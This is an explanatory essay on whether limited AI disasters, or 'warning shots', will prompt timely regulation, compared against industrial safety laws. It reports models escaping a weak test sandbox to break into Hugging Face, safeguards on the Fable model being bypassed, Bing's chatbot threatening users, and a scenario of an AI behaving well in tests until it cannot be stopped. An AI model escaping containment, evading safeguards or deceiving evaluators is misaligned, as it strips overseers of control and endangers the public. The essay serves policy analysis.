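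Recent incidents have also had little time to lead to a law. By early December 2026, only four and a half months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure. Congress took more than a year after the Farmington explosion to pass the coal Act of 1969.

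## The argument from industrial history to AI warning shots

The hope that a warning shot will bring good AI rules in time depends on five premises:

1. AI will cause a limited disaster before it causes an irreversible one.
2. People will recognise the limited disaster as a sign of worse to come.
3. Governments will then pass rules.
4. The rules will fit the greater danger.
5. The rules will take effect before that danger arrives.

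The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise is 80 per cent likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about a third. Someone could therefore find every premise plausible and still think it unwise to rely on the conclusion. Even if the argument fails, good rules could come about without a catastrophe, as California's SB 53 did.

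### Will a limited disaster come first?

Every disaster in the industrial cases was limited enough that governments could still pass safety laws afterwards. The *Sultana* explosion, for example, killed more than 1,700 people, but Congress could still pass a stricter law.

People who expect the same of AI often reason that weak models will try to do harm and fail many times before strong ones succeed. They also argue that, with many developers at work, the least careful one is likely to cause trouble early. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen mentions both arguments in a sceptical essay, *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which hurt no one, is the sort of early failure these people predict.

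Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everybody. A page on the book's website, *Will there be warning shots?*, accepts that weaker AI may cause disasters first, but argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. It also argues that harm need not grow in proportion to ability, so being a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not mean an AI will destroy a tenth of the planet.

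American coal mines also give some reason to doubt that small failures are a good guide to large ones. The death rate from small accidents barely correlated with the number of deaths in disasters, so a safety official who watched only the small accidents would have learned little about the risk of an explosion.

Limited AI incidents have clearly come first, so the premise is already partly true. It is much less certain that AI will cause a disaster that is large enough to shock legislators but still leaves them time to act.

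### Will people recognise it?

Gwern's main objection is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot does no terrible harm, so anyone who already thought the danger exaggerated can call it a minor bug. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. It could not carry out the threats, so many people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and Sydney became a running joke. Gwern compares this with the near misses of the Cold War, which some people take as evidence that nuclear war was never likely.

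Holly Elmore, who calls the hope for warning shots a myth, expects confusion even if thousands of people die. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and decides that its patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

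In Elmore's view, an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Her example of a successful warning is ChatGPT. She knew enough about language and computing to be shocked that a machine could hold a conversation. Within months she had left her job and founded the campaign group PauseAI US.

An explosion in one gassy coal mine gave legislators good evidence that others would explode, because dozens already had. Even so, after the Hartley accident some people argued from past statistics that a similar disaster was unlikely. Treating a limited AI disaster as a warning of human extinction would require a harder inference, because legislators would have to infer a harm that nobody has ever seen from a much smaller one.

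Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in show how far people can disagree about a single event. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three. Some people admired the models' ability, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called it "quite mind-blowing". People worried about human extinction felt vindicated. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain them.

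They also disagreed about the remedy. Delangue wanted open models without restrictions because commercial models had refused to help his company analyse the attack (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities.

Repeated incidents may also attract less attention each time. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Congress passed few mining laws when coal disasters happened about once a month, but once disasters had become rare, it acted less than six months after Sago.

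### Will governments act?

Most American coal disasters did not lead to a new Act of Congress, but most of the very largest since 1940 led to one within two years. If AI followed the same pattern, small incidents would change little and a very large one would probably lead to legislation. But six mining disasters are weak evidence about a different technology.

Rules for AI may also need agreement between countries, because companies in several countries build advanced models. Governments reached agreements quickly after two earlier international crises, which is encouraging. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries early of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them after one. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica,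 and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals responsible.

Much of the work for both agreements was done earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Scientists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and by the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. These cases resemble Armagh, where the minister could act within weeks because others had spent years preparing the remedy.

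Other crises led to weaker agreements or none. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 led only to a non-binding plan. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point about COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even the possibility seemed a good reason to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

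ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted governments to act before any disaster had occurred. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, several countries set up AI safety institutes, and Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence that a surprising new ability can move AI up the political agenda. But the summit's declaration was not binding, and the EU already had a draft law to amend.

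American officials reacted to another new ability in 2026, before it had caused a large disaster. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed security officials and financial regulators. According to Kahn and Forlini, President Trump issued an order in early June inviting developers to give the government access to new models thirty days before release. The government then used export controls to make Anthropic disable Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

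Congress has moved more slowly. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. After the elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new members had an appetite for strict rules, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

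By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals that would each create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of one, the FRONTIER Act, would have.

The Hugging Face incident probably contributed to this change, but other events did too. IAPP reported that, according to people close to the Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive. If a law does pass, it would be a mistake to credit it to a single event simply because that event came first.

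A shock can also lead governments to speed up. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress spent heavily on science and education to catch up. If Americans thought China was ahead after an AI incident, they might respond the same way.

### Will the rules fit the danger?

The laws that followed the Hartley and Armagh disasters addressed what had gone wrong because the remedies were simple and already known. Other laws were poorly matched to the problem at first, and Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* presents several of them as lessons for AI.

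The Steamboat Act of 1838 required "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked in 1852, it had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. It had also been racing another boat, and the stricter law that followed still did not forbid racing.

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* shocked readers with its account of filthy meatpacking plants, and that year Congress passed laws on meat inspection and on food and drugs. Large meatpackers came to support the inspection law, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors, because it could restore public confidence. The drug law dealt with labels, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Makers did not have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it until a 1938 law required it.

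Lindsey's other warning comes from a law that was too strict. From 1865 a self-propelled vehicle on a British road could go no faster than four miles an hour, or two in towns, and someone had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, some of which had already killed people, but the same rules later applied to one-ton motor cars. Parliament did not repeal the flag rule and raise the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896.

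Lindsey concludes that regulators need technical knowledge, central oversight and rules they can revise. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how early to act. Steamboat passengers died while Congress waited to improve vague laws, and British car makers spent years under a law that had become absurd. Both legislatures could eventually correct their mistakes.

As drafted, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the July break-in that helped prompt it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would cover only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to other people. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

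Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the wrong problem. In her view, OpenAI described its failure as proof of its models' extraordinary power, and legislators accepted that description. She would require companies to report incidents and to let independent auditors check how they contain models during tests, and she would make companies liable for harm to outsiders. She also warns that a poor rule can be hard to replace, as cookie notices on websites have been.

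Her proposals fit the July incident better than the bill does. Someone who expects superintelligence might reply that this is not enough, because better security for today's tests will not contain a much more capable system. A terrorist's use of AI to make a biological weapon could also prompt a response that fails to address superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which companies respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

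### Six conditions compared

The industrial laws came more easily where several conditions were present. AI has most of them only in part.

| Condition | Factories, mines and railways | AI in December 2026 | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated deaths | Thousands a year in the worst industries | Some deaths linked to chatbots and driverless cars; no accident with mass deaths | Partly |
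| Visible cause | Usually, though some inquiries could not find it | Records can show what a model did, but not fully why | Partly |
| Known remedy | Second mine exits, automatic brakes and couplers | Better containment and audits; no proven way to control superintelligence | Partly |
| Organised group of victims | Miners' and railway workers' unions | Some bereaved parents; otherwise mainly advocacy groups | Mostly lacks |
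| Inspectorate | British factories from 1833 and mines from 1850 | Voluntary testing; no American inspectorate with a general right to enter AI laboratories | Lacks in the United States |
| Rising liability costs | Premiums and lawsuits rose before American compensation laws | Lawsuits and new insurance exclusions; unclear liability for harm to outsiders | Partly |

The lack of an inspectorate may matter most, because inspectors found out why accidents happened and recommended remedies before the next one. If Anyone Builds It uses the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, to show that a good investigation needs people who understand the system. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the misbehaviour becomes rare, without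 learning exactly what caused it.

That contrast is fair for a model's inner workings but less so for the systems around it. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI's reply to questions from Congress revealed ordinary security errors, including a badly built sandbox. His office also complained in the letter that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had asked for. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but neither is a public inspectorate, and their position was much like that of the Bureau of Mines before 1941.

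This may be changing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given the largest developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor paid by the company is more like a boiler insurer's engineer than a factory inspector, so the audits' effect depends a good deal on whether the auditor can report to the government and what happens if the company ignores the advice.

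Advocates can do some of the work that unions did. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the July incident a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation. Outsiders also mattered in the industrial cases, including Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer, and Lord Ashley, who never worked in a mill. But the railway brotherhoods had members who coupled cars every day and would still want a law after the newspapers lost interest. By contrast, most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill do not think of themselves as a group.

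American employers accepted workers' compensation partly because they could no longer predict what an accident would cost. AI developers might likewise ask for clear duties if courts began to make them pay for harm to outsiders. Klonick found no clear liability for the July break-in, so the pressure from liability is still weak.

### Industrial lags and AI progress

AI models can improve a lot while legislators are still discussing a bill. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a reasoning test. Humans could solve every environment in it, but leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

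That took about eight months. The table divides four industrial lags by eight months to show how many such periods would fit into each.

| Lag | From | To | Eight-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 days | Armagh collision, 1889 | British railway Act of 1889 | One-third |
| 13 months | Farmington explosion, 1968 | US coal Act of 1969 | 1.6 |
| 12 years | Board of Trade's brake circular, 1877 | British railway Act of 1889 | 18 |
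| 31 years | Founding of the Bureau of Mines, 1910 | Federal inspectors' right to enter coal mines, 1941 | 46.5 |

One test is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress as a whole, and a higher score does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. But the comparison shows why the starting point matters. The 79-day and 12-year lags both end with the same railway Act. A government could match the shorter lag only if someone had already done the kind of work that was done during the longer one.

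Some of that work exists for AI. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, and Congress has several detailed bills. But by 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed a law in response. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu, its sponsor, hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

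Putting a law into effect also takes time. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. If Congress matched the Armagh timetable and passed the act 79 days after a future disaster, the rules would be due 169 days after the disaster, or about five and a half months. Companies would then need time to comply.

AI companies could comply with a safety law much faster than the railways did, because the railways had to refit huge numbers of cars. A company can often withdraw a model or change its safeguards without building anything new. Anthropic disabled two models for all their users in June, when the government imposed export controls. This only works if the model is still on the company's own computers, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

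Delay can also leave an AI law outdated before it passes, a problem that coal mining law mostly did not have. Miners faced much the same danger in 1862 as in 1835, so a second exit was still useful, but AI can change while a bill is waiting. Lindsey makes this criticism of SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security had projected that the cost of a training run of the size specified in the bill would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The Kill Switch Act also uses a $100 million threshold. The newest models may still exceed it, because developers keep spending more, but models as capable as today's could soon fall below it.

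### If there is only one chance

Safety law in these industries improved largely through successive corrections, as with the three steamboat laws. People died before each improvement, but enough of society remained to learn from their deaths. If an AI disaster killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to control the systems they had built, nobody could pass a better law afterwards, however reliably legislators had responded to mine explosions.

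The best reply is that most AI harms may not be like this. Fraud, cyberattacks, dangerous advice from chatbots and driverless-car accidents can happen many times, and governments can change a rule that fails to prevent them. For these harms the industrial record is a reasonable guide, and demanding that every AI rule be right the first time could repeat the mistake of the red flag law. Dealing with common harms could also give governments the inspectors, incident records and legal powers they would need in an emergency.

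Whether those institutions would help against an irreversible disaster depends on how closely the failures of strong AI systems resemble those of weak ones. If a much more capable model escaped through the kind of badly built sandbox that OpenAI used in July, fixing sandboxes now would also reduce the larger risk. If the model instead behaved well in every test and caused harm only once people could no longer stop it, inspectors might have a long record of smaller incidents and still miss the danger.

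Elmore and the supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore want governments to act on the evidence they already have. They can still accept that a disaster can speed up a law. The book's website gives the invasion of Iraq as an example of how prepared people can use a shock. Some American officials wanted to topple Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they used the attacks to win support for doing so, although Iraq had not carried them out. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence from being developed could use a smaller AI disaster in the same way, but so could companies that want permission to build it faster.
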